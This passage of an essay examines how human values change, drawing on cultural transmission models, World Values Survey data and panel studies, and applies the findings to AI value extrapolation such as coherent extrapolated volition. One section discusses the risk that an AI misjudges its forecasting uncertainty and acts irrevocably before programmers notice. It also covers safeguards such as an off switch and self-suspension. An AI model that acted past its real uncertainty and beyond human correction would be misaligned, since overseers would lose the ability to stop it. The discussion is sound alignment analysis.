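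The experiments are good evidence that both mechanisms exist, but wanting a plastic disc is very different from a lifelong commitment to freedom. The history is more speculative, as Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge when they discuss England's early textile industry.

Whether imitation makes people more alike also depends on whom they copy. People prefer to copy those who seem similar to them, skilled or of high status. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that a medieval French serf probably copied other serfs, because he saw nobles as a different sort of person. People today may be more willing to copy the rich, because they see the rich as fellow citizens. If a billion teenagers see the same singer as someone like them, imitating that singer could make their values converge.

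### Why minority values persist

Small religious groups often last for many generations among neighbours who don't share their faith, which wouldn't happen if children always copied the majority. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) explains this with a model in which parents make an effort to pass on their own values.

Suppose everybody holds either value A or value B, and a share *q* of adults hold A. Each parent has one child. An A parent succeeds in passing on A directly with probability *d*(A). If she fails, the child copies a random adult, who holds A with probability *q*. Her child therefore ends up with A with probability

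*d*(A) + (1 − *d*(A)) × *q*.

B parents do the same with their own effort, *d*(B). Adding up all the children, the share who hold A changes in each generation by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*d*(A) − *d*(B)).

If the two groups try equally hard, the share stays where it is. If A parents always tried harder, A would eventually take over.

But parents choose how hard they try to pass on their values. Bisin and Verdier assume parents love their children but judge their children's lives by the parents' own values, which they call "imperfect empathy". A devout mother may think her son would be worse off as an atheist, even if he were contented. The loss she would see in this is her stake, *s*(A). Suppose an effort of *d* lowers her utility by ½*d*².

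An A parent's effort matters only if her child would otherwise have picked up B, and the probability of that is 1 − *q*. Her best effort is therefore (1 − *q*) × *s*(A), and a B parent's is *q* × *s*(B). Parents in a small minority try harder than parents in a large majority because their children are less likely to pick up the parents' values from neighbours.

Now suppose the stakes are 0.6 for A parents and 0.4 for B parents. If 10% of adults hold A, A parents make an effort of 0.54 and B parents 0.04, so A spreads. If 90% hold A, the efforts are 0.06 and 0.36, so A declines. The two efforts are equal, at 0.24 each, when 60% of adults hold A. The population moves toward this mixture from any other, as long as some adults hold each value.

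The shares of people holding A and B stay the same, even though more than a third of children end up with a different value from their parents. In each generation, about 30% of A parents' children take up B and 46% of B parents' children take up A. Because there are more A parents, equal numbers of children switch in each direction.

Returning to the mixture can take a very long time. If a conquest left 90% of people holding A, the share would be about 75% after five generations and 65% after ten generations, or some 250 years. Parents' stakes are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

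A's share settles at *s*(A) divided by the sum of the two stakes, so it depends only on how much each group of parents would mind a child who disagreed, not on which value people have better reasons to hold. Suppose a few tolerant families introduce a third value, C, with a stake of 0.1. Even as a tiny minority, they make an effort of no more than 0.1, against 0.24 for everybody else, so C disappears. The values that survive in this model tend to be those whose holders are least willing to see their children give them up. This makes aggregation harder, because it is easier to aggregate values when people can tolerate each other's.

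Bisin and Verdier contrast this with natural selection. If parents made no special effort and B parents always had more children, B would take over completely. If parents do make an effort, a higher birth rate only changes the shares at which A and B settle. If B parents had twice as many children as A parents, A's share would fall from 60% to about 43%. This makes it less likely that a fast-growing religious group would replace everyone else, as in Hanson's scenario. But the calculation assumes that children copy a random adult if their parents fail to convince them, and insular groups work hard to keep their children from copying outsiders.

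Some versions of the model don't preserve diversity. In one, which Bisin and Verdier name after the saying that it takes a village to raise a child, a parent's effort works only if the first outsider the child meets agrees with the parent. Minority parents then have little reason to make the effort. With the same stakes of 0.6 and 0.4, A takes over if it starts above 40% and vanishes if it starts below. So a small difference in how children learn can replace a stable mixture with an outcome where one side takes over, and the starting shares determine which.

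In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier cite widespread evidence that ethnic and religious traits survive across generations. This fits the version of the model with a stable mixture, but it isn't much of an independent test because the same evidence prompted much of the work on such models. The model also treats values as something people either have or lack. Real people can be slightly religious, or move a little towards their neighbours each year, and we need surveys to find out whether they do.

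### Changes across countries

The main source of data is the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. Inglehart and Baker's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000) used its first three waves, which covered 65 societies and 75% of the world's population. It found evidence that economic development changes basic values, with richer societies moving away from absolute norms, but also that distinctive cultural traditions persist despite development.

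Both can be true because movement in a common direction doesn't imply convergence. If two cars start a mile apart and drive north at the same speed, they end up much farther north but still a mile apart.

The differences between countries also follow a fairly regular pattern. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports Inglehart's finding that two dimensions account for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty questions about subjects from politics to sexual behaviour. One dimension runs from traditional to secular and rational values. The same two dimensions reappeared when researchers added 23 countries, and the paper uses them to predict where countries in the survey's next wave would fall.

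Later waves show countries moving apart. By 2022, the survey had covered 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once, and 40 questions about values had appeared in all seven waves. With every answer put on a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' averages became more spread out over time on 27 of the 40 questions.

The spread in values grew most on questions about letting people live as they choose. From the first wave to the last, it rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. It rose by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children. Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more permissive on the seven questions that diverged most, while the averages for Asia and Africa hardly changed.

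On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. On other questions, countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so both became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half.

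Values seem to be converging within regions while regions drift apart. If Morris were right that people's values follow from how they get their energy, we might expect Canada and Hong Kong to have become more alike, since both run on fossil fuels and incomes in both rose from about $25,000 a person to about $50,000. Countries with similar incomes have had fairly similar values throughout the past 40 years, but geography has come to matter more than it did. On a standardised measure, the link between countries being near each other and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh.

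This divergence is easy to overstate. A typical country's distance from the world median grew by only about 0.003 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. The large percentages come from a handful of questions. They also compare a first wave that covered few countries with later waves that covered many, and adding more varied countries would make values look more spread out even if nobody had changed. The change in coverage can't be the whole explanation, because values also diverged among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves. The divergence has also slowed. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were farther apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear difference between the 2000s and the 2010s.

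A harder problem is that divergence may be a stage on the way to convergence. Suppose almost everybody in two countries once thought homosexuality was never justifiable. Acceptance then rises to 80% in one country, and fifty years later it does the same in the other. The countries end up as alike as they began, but a survey in between finds them far apart and still separating. Forty years of data can't rule this out. Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience is evidence against it, since a country that is merely late shouldn't be moving in the opposite direction. That trend may eventually reverse, but we can't tell from the survey when it would.

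### Differences within countries

National averages also hide most of the differences between people. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about their patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfair treatment. Countries differed substantially, but people within the same country differed even more.

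Most of the variation in patience is between people in the same country, so it would remain even if every country came to have the same average patience. A patient Brazilian may have more in common with a patient Pole than with her own brother, at least when it comes to saving money. Someone aggregating the preferences of a single country would therefore already face much of the difficulty of aggregating everybody's.

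Falk and colleagues also found that preferences vary with age, gender and cognitive ability, and that some of these relationships differ between countries. This partly fits Rogers's theory, which predicts that patience varies with age. But the differences in these relationships between countries are harder to explain by a single evolved rule that works the same way everywhere.

This result for traits such as patience and trust may not extend to views on divorce or obedience. Two countries could have very similar spreads of patience but disagree strongly about divorce. On the moral and social questions in the World Values Survey, disagreement within countries has risen in some and fallen in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens agree more also tend to differ more from the rest of the world. For example, Sweden and Norway have moved towards a consensus that divorce and abortion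 are justifiable, while Ghana has formed a consensus around different values.

### Whether adults change their minds

The World Values Survey interviews new people in every wave, so it can't show whether individuals have changed. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. The data run from 2006 to 2014 and cover 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour.

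One survey question is whether people agree that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who doesn't work. Suppose a man agrees in 2008 and disagrees in 2010. If he has changed his mind, he will probably disagree again in 2012. But his view may be settled, and he may have given one unusual answer because he was in a bad mood or misread the question. In that case, his 2008 answer predicts his 2012 answer as well as his 2010 answer does.

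Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer, *y*₃, from the first two:

*y*₃ = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁].

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ measures how much more weight the recent answer deserves. φ is 0.5 if everybody has a settled view, and rises towards 1 if people change their minds for good.

For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of the 183 there was no evidence of lasting change. For example, 2,259 people were asked three times whether abortion should be legal after a rape, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first interview and the second. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that there is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. That share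 was below 1% for most questions and never above 5%.

These counts are probably too low. If some people really changed their minds, fewer than 257 were giving temporary answers, so fewer than 129 would have repeated the new answer by chance. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 repeated their answer by chance, the total would be the 147 that Kiley and Vaisey observed. Those 37 people are 1.6% of the sample.

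If 1% of adults changed their minds for good in every two-year period, and each adult was equally likely to do so, about 18% would have changed at least once after forty years. At 1.6%, the figure would be about 28%. So even if few adults change their views between one interview and the next, that doesn't justify treating those views as fixed when extrapolating decades ahead.

Lasting change depended on age for 22 questions, and for most of these it was more common among the young. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change after age 30 in general political views or in views on whether people can be trusted. They argue that most people have settled views about gender, family and race by age 18. Changes in behaviour, such as going to church or joining a political party, were more likely to last than changes in private opinion, perhaps because other people help to keep them going, as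 when friends made at church make it harder to stop attending.

Longer studies may find more change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from surveys that followed people for only a few years. That evidence conflicts with growing evidence from longer surveys, in which people's attitudes changed after major life transitions. Lersch uses six long-running surveys to develop a model that allows for both a lasting effect of early experience and later change. This seems sensible, because few people have a first child or lose a husband in any four-year period, but most eventually go through at least one such event.

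### Changing views of same-sex relationships

Attitudes to gay people are an important exception to the general pattern. Answers to all six General Social Survey questions about gay rights showed evidence of lasting change in individual adults. Kiley and Vaisey expected this, because the subject was constantly in the news during those years and leading politicians, including Barack Obama, announced their support for gay marriage.

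Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed considerably in recent years, but there was much weaker evidence that individuals had changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that support grew mainly because younger people with different views replaced older ones. Similar changes in public opinion can therefore happen in very different ways.

Kiley and Vaisey's method may also understate how many people changed their views of gay rights, because it detects only changes in people's positions relative to one another. If every adult in the country became one point more accepting on a ten-point scale between each interview and the next, everybody would have changed for good, but their relative positions would be the same. The equation's α term would absorb the whole shift, and φ would stay at 0.5.

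Replacement alone is unlikely to explain why the average rating of homosexuality in Canada rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 in 2020. Suppose that a third of the adults in Canada in 2020 had not been adults there in 2000, and that nobody else changed their rating. The new adults would then have to rate homosexuality 0.75 higher, on average, than the people they replaced. If those people had averaged 0.2, the new adults would have to average 0.95, with nearly all of them choosing the most accepting answer. That is hard to believe, so many Canadians who were already adults in 2000 must have changed their answers.

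This matters for extrapolation because it shows that adults can change their views on a question many of them once considered a matter of basic morality. Its implications for reflection are less clear. Some people probably changed their minds because a son or a colleague came out and they saw that their old beliefs about gay people were false. Others may have followed their party's leaders, and would have followed them in the opposite direction too.

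### How societies change when people don't

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few people held this view that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A society can change this much even if no adult changes their mind, because younger generations with different views replace older ones.

The majority view in a country can reverse without any adult changing their mind. Suppose 20% of adults now support a reform, 80% of people who turn 18 from now on support it, and everyone keeps the view they had at 18. If adulthood lasts 60 years and the population is steady, support rises to 40% after 20 years, 60% after 40 and 80% after 60.

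If an AI extrapolated the values of each adult alive at the start and then combined them, it might find that their views were very stable and that most of them opposed the reform. If it instead forecast what the society would value in sixty years, it would find a large majority in favour. Both results could be correct, so whoever runs the procedure has to decide whose values count. When people's views settle early, this decision could matter much more than how long anybody reflects.

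Generational replacement is also weak evidence that the new values are better. A woman who abandons a view after hearing the arguments has at least compared it with the alternative, while her granddaughter, who grew up with the new view, may never have seriously considered the old one. The young may still be right and have good reasons for their view, but replacing their grandparents doesn't show that their grandparents would have agreed with them on reflection.

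In the transmission model the opposite can happen, and a society's totals stay the same while a third of children depart from their parents' values. We therefore can't infer from stable totals that families pass their values on unchanged, or from stable individuals that a society will stay as it is.

### What survey answers measure

All of this evidence consists of answers to questions, and many of the questions mix values with beliefs. A man who thinks that working mothers can't be close to their children may change his answer after watching his daughter hold a job and raise children, even though he could care about children as much as before.

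Other questions limit how many answers people can give. When the World Values Survey asks which qualities are important in a child, people can pick no more than five from a list. If Australians came to care more about independence and imagination, some would have to drop obedience to make room, even if they still disliked disobedient children. A fall from 39% to 18% could reflect a new ranking of values that people still hold. People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, which is one of the doubts about the cable television study. If it has become embarrassing in Canada to disapprove of gay people, some of the change in the ratings may reflect politeness.

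Random error, by contrast, makes people look less stable than they are. When Kiley and Vaisey combined several questions on one subject, such as abortion, people's answers became more consistent from one interview to the next but showed no more sign of lasting change than answers to single questions did. This suggests that many people have a settled view that any single question measures badly. People may not have much of a view on other subjects, such as how much the government should spend on particular things, where their answers were quite inconsistent.

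Researchers can check some survey answers against behaviour. Falk and colleagues used experiments to choose their questions, adjusted the sums of money for each country, and tested the questions in various countries before the main survey. This gives us more reason to trust their data on patience or altruism than answers to unchecked questions. It is less clear what experiment could confirm that someone really thinks divorce is justifiable.

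Even an honest and accurate answer doesn't show whether a value is basic. Parents in a dangerous city may prize obedience because a child who ignores a warning can get hurt, while parents somewhere safer don't need it as much. If so, both groups may care equally about their children's safety, and the growing gap between their answers would come from their different circumstances. This would fit the sixty-society study, which found that people everywhere approved of helping their families.

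But parents who begin by wanting obedience for the sake of safety may come to want it for its own sake, as the rats did with the signal. The experimenters could tell the two cases apart in rats by making the sugar worthless and watching what the rats did. To test this in parents, researchers could follow families who move from the dangerous city to a safe one, ask the parents every few years how much obedience matters, and see whether their answers change once they know the danger has gone.

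## How far ahead values can be extrapolated

A survey can measure what a person values this year, but extrapolating her values also requires working out what she would value after much more learning and experience. To give a rough idea of how far ahead this might reach, Yudkowsky imagines giving someone new knowledge, having her think for a year, or seeing what she came to believe after growing up for another fifty years. Whether anyone could predict the result depends on what makes values change.

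Genetic equilibrium is the most hopeful case for extrapolating values far ahead. If natural selection produced people's concern for their children and their dislike of being cheated, and takes thousands of years to change such traits, both will almost certainly persist in 2300 as long as nobody interferes. But these inherited values leave many outcomes unranked, and the passage of time doesn't change that. An extrapolator could be sure that people in 2300 will love their children but have no idea whether they will think it right to choose their children's genes.

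If values are conditional adaptations, as Buchanan and Powell think concern for outsiders is, the extrapolator must also choose the circumstances in which people reflect. She can't make that choice by forecasting which circumstances are likely. If she estimated that peace in 2080 is twice as likely as war, she might learn which answer about refugees people will probably give, but not which one they would want on reflection.

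If values and technology influence each other, the order of events matters too. Suppose one country passes strict privacy laws and then gets cheap cameras, while another gets the cameras first. People in the first country may grow up thinking of filming strangers as a kind of theft, while people in the second see nothing wrong with it. Someone who knew everything else about both populations beforehand couldn't have predicted their attitudes without knowing whether the laws or the cameras would come first in each country.

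### Choosing a baseline

Any extrapolation must start from the values people have under some set of conditions. Dearnaley considers several of these baselines for an AI whose goal is to learn what humans value and act on it. He would have the AI discount values that people hold only because somebody has damaged them, for instance by lying to them, terrifying them or addicting them to heroin. This seems right, but an undamaged child still picks up many of her values from where she happens to grow up, so most of the choice of baseline remains open.

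An adaptationist might take as a baseline the upbringing humans evolved for, in a band of hunter-gatherers on the African savanna. Dearnaley objects that people raised this way would know a lot about hunting, gathering and making stone tools but very little philosophy, and would have no experience of anything that requires later technology. Hunter-gatherer cultures also vary a great deal, so this baseline wouldn't give a single set of values.

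Human values just before superintelligence would be much easier to study, because people are leaving an enormous record of what they think. But Dearnaley points out that these people have had little or no exposure to advanced genetic engineering or to uploading (running a person's mind on a computer). Their views on both are naive and would become less useful as the technology advanced.

This baseline would also preserve the prejudices of one generation. Arbital reports a version of this worry in which ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. An AI could instead average over everyone who has ever lived, of whom about one in fourteen is alive now. Dearnaley notes that this would give more weight to people who lived before modern science, and that finding out what people in Ice Age North America valued would be very hard.

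An AI that tried to work out what people would value now if AI weren't influencing them would have nobody to survey, because those people don't exist. A world without AI might be one that had banned it, in which case its people would be unusually cautious about risk. Dearnaley thinks imagining AIs that try hard not to influence anyone is no better, because an AI that does anything significant will affect people somehow and has a lot of choice about how. Even chess programs have changed how people play chess and what they think of it.

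Yudkowsky faced a related difficulty in 2004. CEV extrapolates what people will come to value, but its own actions are one of the main influences on that future. He was still working out how to prevent an infinite recursion.

Averaging people's values over a long period would at least stop the AI from following every fashion. Dearnaley thinks this might be a useful supplement to another solution, but that by itself it only delays the problem. If values move steadily in one direction, a fifty-year average follows them about 25 years behind.

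Some of these objections are weaker if the baseline is only a starting point. CEV is based on what people would think about uploading if they knew more, not on what they think now. The hunter-gatherer's views could change too, since she could in principle learn philosophy. But somebody then has to decide what to teach her and in what order, and if the order affects her conclusions, the baseline leaves much of the result undetermined.

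Dearnaley also suggests using many starting points. An AI would model the world just before superintelligence, make small random changes to the model and predict how each version would develop. It would drop the histories in which humanity died out or lost control of its future, then have the people in each remaining history rate the values of all the others. People would generally rate their own values highest, but these self-ratings should cancel out, leaving the values that people in other histories found most acceptable.

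This is a nice idea, but deciding which histories count as bad already requires some values. Dearnaley argues that if people in those histories adopt the same method, they will all try to please each other and become more alike, so the AI will no longer be collecting independent opinions. The method also depends on being able to predict how societies develop.

### Whether small errors multiply

Dearnaley doubts that an AI could make such predictions very far ahead for any single history. CEV depends on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", which he thinks partly requires forecasting cultural change. He considers cultural change chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences can grow until two histories have little in common.

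Suppose an AI's estimate of people's values starts with an error *e*₀, and the error doubles every *d* years. After *t* years, the error is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose the AI predicts what share of people will approve of something, and its error starts at 1 percentage point and doubles every ten years. The error is 2 points after ten years, 4 after twenty, 32 after fifty and 64 after sixty. A sixty-year forecast of 20% would then be compatible with a real figure of 84%.

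Better measurement would extend the forecast only modestly. If the AI measured people's present values ten times as accurately, its error would still reach 64% after about 93 years, just 33 years later than before. To forecast two centuries ahead with an error of no more than 10%, it would have to know people's present values to within about one part in ten million. It is hard to see what such precision would mean for something like a person's attitude to divorce.

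But nobody has measured a doubling time for errors about human values, or shown that there is one. If errors doubled every hundred years, a 1% error would grow to only about 1.5% in sixty years, and extrapolating that far would be fairly easy.

A series of events can be irregular without small errors multiplying, so Dearnaley's observation that fashions never repeat exactly is weak evidence that societies are chaotic. Sudden change isn't good evidence either. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model, the stigma of premarital sex collapsed suddenly, but anyone who had the model and knew how contraception would improve could have predicted the collapse.

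Knowing how contraception would improve is the difficult part. Dearnaley argues more convincingly here that people can't predict inventions in any detail without already having made them. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for how quickly computer chips improve, worked well for decades but couldn't predict which kind of chip design would win.

He adds that once superintelligent AIs exist, forecasting the culture would mean forecasting everything they decide and discover. If a simulation that used little computing power could do this accurately and faster than the AIs, people would use it instead. So there may never be spare computing power to simulate history in advance, whether or not values are chaotic.

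Even if we can't predict exactly what people will value, we may be able to predict the range. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Birmingham on a given day in March 2060, but they can be confident that the month will be colder than July. Dearnaley accepts that values may also change unpredictably within a range they seldom leave. The sixty-society study offers some support for this, since societies with very different histories approved of cooperation.

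A predicted range is useful only if it rules something out. Suppose an AI forecasts a thousand possible histories, and people condemn torturing children in 990 of them but accept polygamy in 510. The AI has learned something about torture and almost nothing about polygamy. An average across the histories can also mislead. If 20% of people put family before country in half of the histories and 80% do in the other half, the average of 50% doesn't describe any of them. Dearnaley suggests checking whether the histories fall into groups like this. He is less sure how to handle such groups, because if there were a sensible compromise between them, history might not have split there.

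How far ahead an AI can predict a person's values also depends on the kind of extrapolation. It can work out that Fred would ask for the other box if he knew where the diamond was without forecasting history, but working out what he would think after fifty years of conversation is much closer to such a forecast. If he spent those years alone with a library instead, the AI would avoid the errors that come from predicting other people, though his conclusions might still depend on which book he read first and what mood he was in.

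### Waiting where the future is unclear

Yudkowsky expected some of this trouble. He wanted CEV to extrapolate a spread of possibilities instead of a single answer, and to leave people's options open where the spread is large. In his proposal, a young AI that finds the extrapolation too chaotic "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. He thought that if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

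Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement and predictability to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

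An AI that follows these rules won't rebuild society around a sixty-year forecast that turns out to be wrong. It can also measure people's values again each decade. If each measurement has an error of 1% and errors double every ten years, none of its ten-year forecasts will be off by more than 2%. In the meantime, it could still act on wishes that hardly vary across the possible futures, such as the wish not to starve. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to humanity.

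The drawback is that CEV no longer answers most long-range questions. According to Arbital, the AI should do what most people would "predictably" want, so if few things are predictable beyond a few decades, it will have few instructions about anything later. An AI that keeps remeasuring people's values is also following those values more than extrapolating them. If people gradually come to hold values they would once have rejected, the AI will follow those too.

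An AI cannot always keep everyone's options open until it knows what people would want on reflection. Suppose a couple want to edit an embryo's genes so that their daughter will be less aggressive. If the AI allows this, the daughter loses the chance to grow up with her original temperament. If it makes the couple wait until humanity has decided, they will be too old to go ahead.

The rule of waiting also works only if the AI knows how uncertain it is. Suppose an error of 1% doubles every ten years, but the AI believes it doubles every hundred. Looking sixty years ahead, the AI will estimate the error at 1.5% when it is really 64%, and will see no reason to stop. Yudkowsky's safeguards against such mistakes include an off switch, but the programmers would have to notice the problem before the AI is irrevocably set in motion.

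### Changing human nature on purpose

Genetic engineering, drugs and brain implants may eventually let people change the inherited core of human values, which looked like the part an extrapolator could rely on. A genetic treatment could alter a desire in a single generation. Parents could then pass the change on to their children, and later descendants would not necessarily revert to the original desire.

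Dearnaley tests this with a deliberately small example. He supposes that psychopathy is mostly genetic and affects 2% to 4% of people, though he says he doesn't know how strong the evidence is. The other 96% to 98% have good reason to fear psychopaths, and most would like there to be none. Treating infants could achieve this within a few generations without harming anyone. Many psychopaths would object, because they regard having no conscience as an advantage, but they would be heavily outnumbered. Dearnaley predicts that an AI serving human values would go ahead with the treatment, and he thinks he agrees, although the idea makes him squeamish.

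The treatment would change human values by changing who is born. Anyone who began extrapolating before the treatment would have to consider the psychopaths' objections, but a century later nobody would object.

His other example is that people fighting a war tend to start seeing their enemies as less than human, which makes killing them easier. A country that gave up this capacity altogether would probably lose to one that kept it. So Dearnaley imagines a genetic change that lets people dehumanise only those who have dehumanised others first. If everyone had the change, almost nothing would trigger the response, and people with the old disposition would have no advantage. The new disposition would be in evolutionary equilibrium, as the old one was, but people would have designed it.

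Both changes might be improvements. Dearnaley worries more about a long series of such changes, which he compares to a random walk in a space with many dimensions. A person who keeps taking random steps along a line is certain to return to where she started. On a three-dimensional grid, her chance of ever returning is only about a third, and it falls with each added dimension. If human nature could vary in hundreds of ways, a society that changed at random would almost certainly never return to its starting point.

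People would reject changes to their nature that went against their values at the time, so their values might drift much more slowly than if they chose changes at random. But those values would be changing too, so the rejections would keep people close to their own recent values, not to ours, which is the same problem the time average has.

Dearnaley concludes that something would have to pull values back toward a fixed point. He very tentatively proposes that an AI should count genetically altered values only if the altered people could survive as well as evolved humans in some natural environment with Stone Age technology. The change to how people behave in war would pass this test, but removing psychopathy would not, because any psychopaths who reappeared would find plenty of trusting people to exploit and would spread again. Even after no psychopaths were left, the AI would therefore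 have to keep considering what they would have wanted.

Dearnaley defends the test partly by arguing that evolved values reflect what people needed to survive, whereas an engineer could have designed an artificial value any way she liked. But it is hard to see why what helped people survive on the savanna should decide whose wishes count now. The test also conflicts with CEV's own condition that people be extrapolated as more the people they wish they were. Fred wants to stop hating people, and if a brain implant freed him from his hatred, most of us would say he had become more the person he wished he were. Under Dearnaley's test, his new kindness would not count, because it depends on an implant.

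### When every step looks like an improvement

A simple reply to worries about altered values is that nobody sensible would agree to lose what they care about most. People judge a proposed change by the values they have now. Gandhi wouldn't take a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. If everyone were like this, instrumental values would change as people learned more, but basic values would stay the same.

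The reply works well against large changes to a value that somebody clearly has, but less well when people want their values to change. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong says this is why he doesn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. In his example, he starts by wishing that he valued other people more. The resulting Armstrong makes himself perfectly altruistic toward humans and increases his concern for animals. A third Armstrong then wonders why he should value humans more than animals. A later one might refuse to save a child if it meant destroying an ant's nest. The first Armstrong would probably be appalled by him, even though each version approved of the next.

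Small steps can also change the values of someone who doesn't want them to change. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* imagines that Gandhi can earn money by taking pills that each make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He might accept five, since a Gandhi who is 95% as reluctant is still very unlikely to kill anyone. But that Gandhi is a little less bothered by murder and would accept five more, and so on until he is a killer. The essay suggests picking a stopping point in advance and enforcing it. Gandhi could give a friend his most valuable possessions, to be destroyed if he takes a sixth pill.

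This could work for one man, although five is an arbitrary limit and after five pills Gandhi will want to move it to ten. It is harder for a society, because most of the people who want to move the limit will not be the ones who set it. To enforce it, the founders would need an institution or an AI strong enough to overrule their descendants. Dearnaley calls this a "posthumous veto". It would prevent drift by locking in the founders' values, including their mistakes.

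A society can also gradually come to accept things it once found extreme, without anyone altering their brain. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, gives an example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*. Banning all handguns may seem like a large step in a country that has no handgun ban. Once the country has banned small, cheap handguns, its main options may be to keep that law, ban all handguns or ban all firearms. Banning all handguns is now the middle option, so people who dislike extremes may find it more acceptable than before. Similarly, using gene editing to treat fatal diseases could make using it to treat bad temper look moderate.

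An AI might guard against a bad series of steps by comparing the first self with the last. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, *mahatma armstrong ceved to death*, one proposal is to simulate an argument between the first self and the seventh to see whether the first is convinced. Someone then asks whether being convinced by hypnosis or manipulation would count, and how the AI would distinguish that from legitimate persuasion. The seventh self might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate with less intelligent people.

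The first self may also be the one who is wrong. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He expects something about a good future to horrify us too. He was therefore wary of letting a "Last Judge" accept or reject the outcome of CEV, though he thought one might turn out to be necessary.

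It may help to ask what caused each step. Suppose a man stops hating his neighbour because he learns that the neighbour never stole from him. His earlier self could check the same facts and would probably change his mind too. If he stops because of an implant, there may be no such facts for his earlier self to check. A man who already wished he hated less, as Fred does, might still accept the implant. But a man who thought his hatred was justified would have no reason to defer to his calmer later self, who might approve of the implant only because it changed him.

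## Whether reflection would bring people to agree

Some disputes end when somebody learns the facts. If most moral disagreements were like this, people who knew enough would come to agree, and extrapolating everybody's values would give one answer to most questions. But some might survive any amount of learning. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts. Many philosophers treat such disagreements as evidence against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Fundamental disagreements would also limit coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere.

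### The case for agreement

People begin reflecting with fairly similar values. They inherit much the same evolved psychology, and the sixty-society study found that people almost everywhere approve of the same kinds of cooperation. Two people who both care about fairness and about their children can use those shared values as premises in an argument, while a human and a member of an intelligent species with a very different psychology might have no shared values to use.

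Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. One might think greedy relatives would pressure the dying, while the other thinks safeguards would prevent this. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people admit once someone points them out. Very capable AI could help resolve both kinds of disagreement. The essay quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the job. If he is right, we can infer little from centuries of stalemate in ethics about what better reasoners would conclude.

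It is hard to know how many disagreements reflection would resolve, because people's factual beliefs often follow their moral ones. A woman who thinks euthanasia is murder may be quick to believe stories about greedy relatives pressuring patients to die. A pollster could ask her what she would think if safeguards always prevented this. If she would still want a ban, correcting her beliefs about relatives would not resolve her disagreement with people who support legal euthanasia.

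In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith made the bolder claim that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. To be fully rational in his sense, a person must have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and must have made her desires fit together by looking for principles that explain and justify them. Smith holds that what you have reason to do is what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances. For example, a fully rational version of an alcoholic could safely have one drink, but she would want her actual self to stay out of the bar.

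Smith argues from how people talk about reasons. If you say there is good reason to keep a promise and I say there isn't, we each think the other is mistaken, which would make no sense if we were only reporting our own tastes. He also points out that moral argument has often produced agreement, for instance about slavery. He accepts that people might not come to agree, in which case there would be no moral facts of the kind he describes.

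The way people talk about values is weak evidence that reflection would bring them to agree. Before Einstein, everyone spoke as if there were a single answer to whether two distant events happened at the same moment, but there isn't one. Making each person's desires coherent doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose two fathers each notice that their belief in equal treatment conflicts with their habit of getting jobs for their sons. One gives up the habit, and the other decides that equal treatment doesn't apply to family. Both now have coherent desires, but they disagree more than before.

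### Choosing an idealised self

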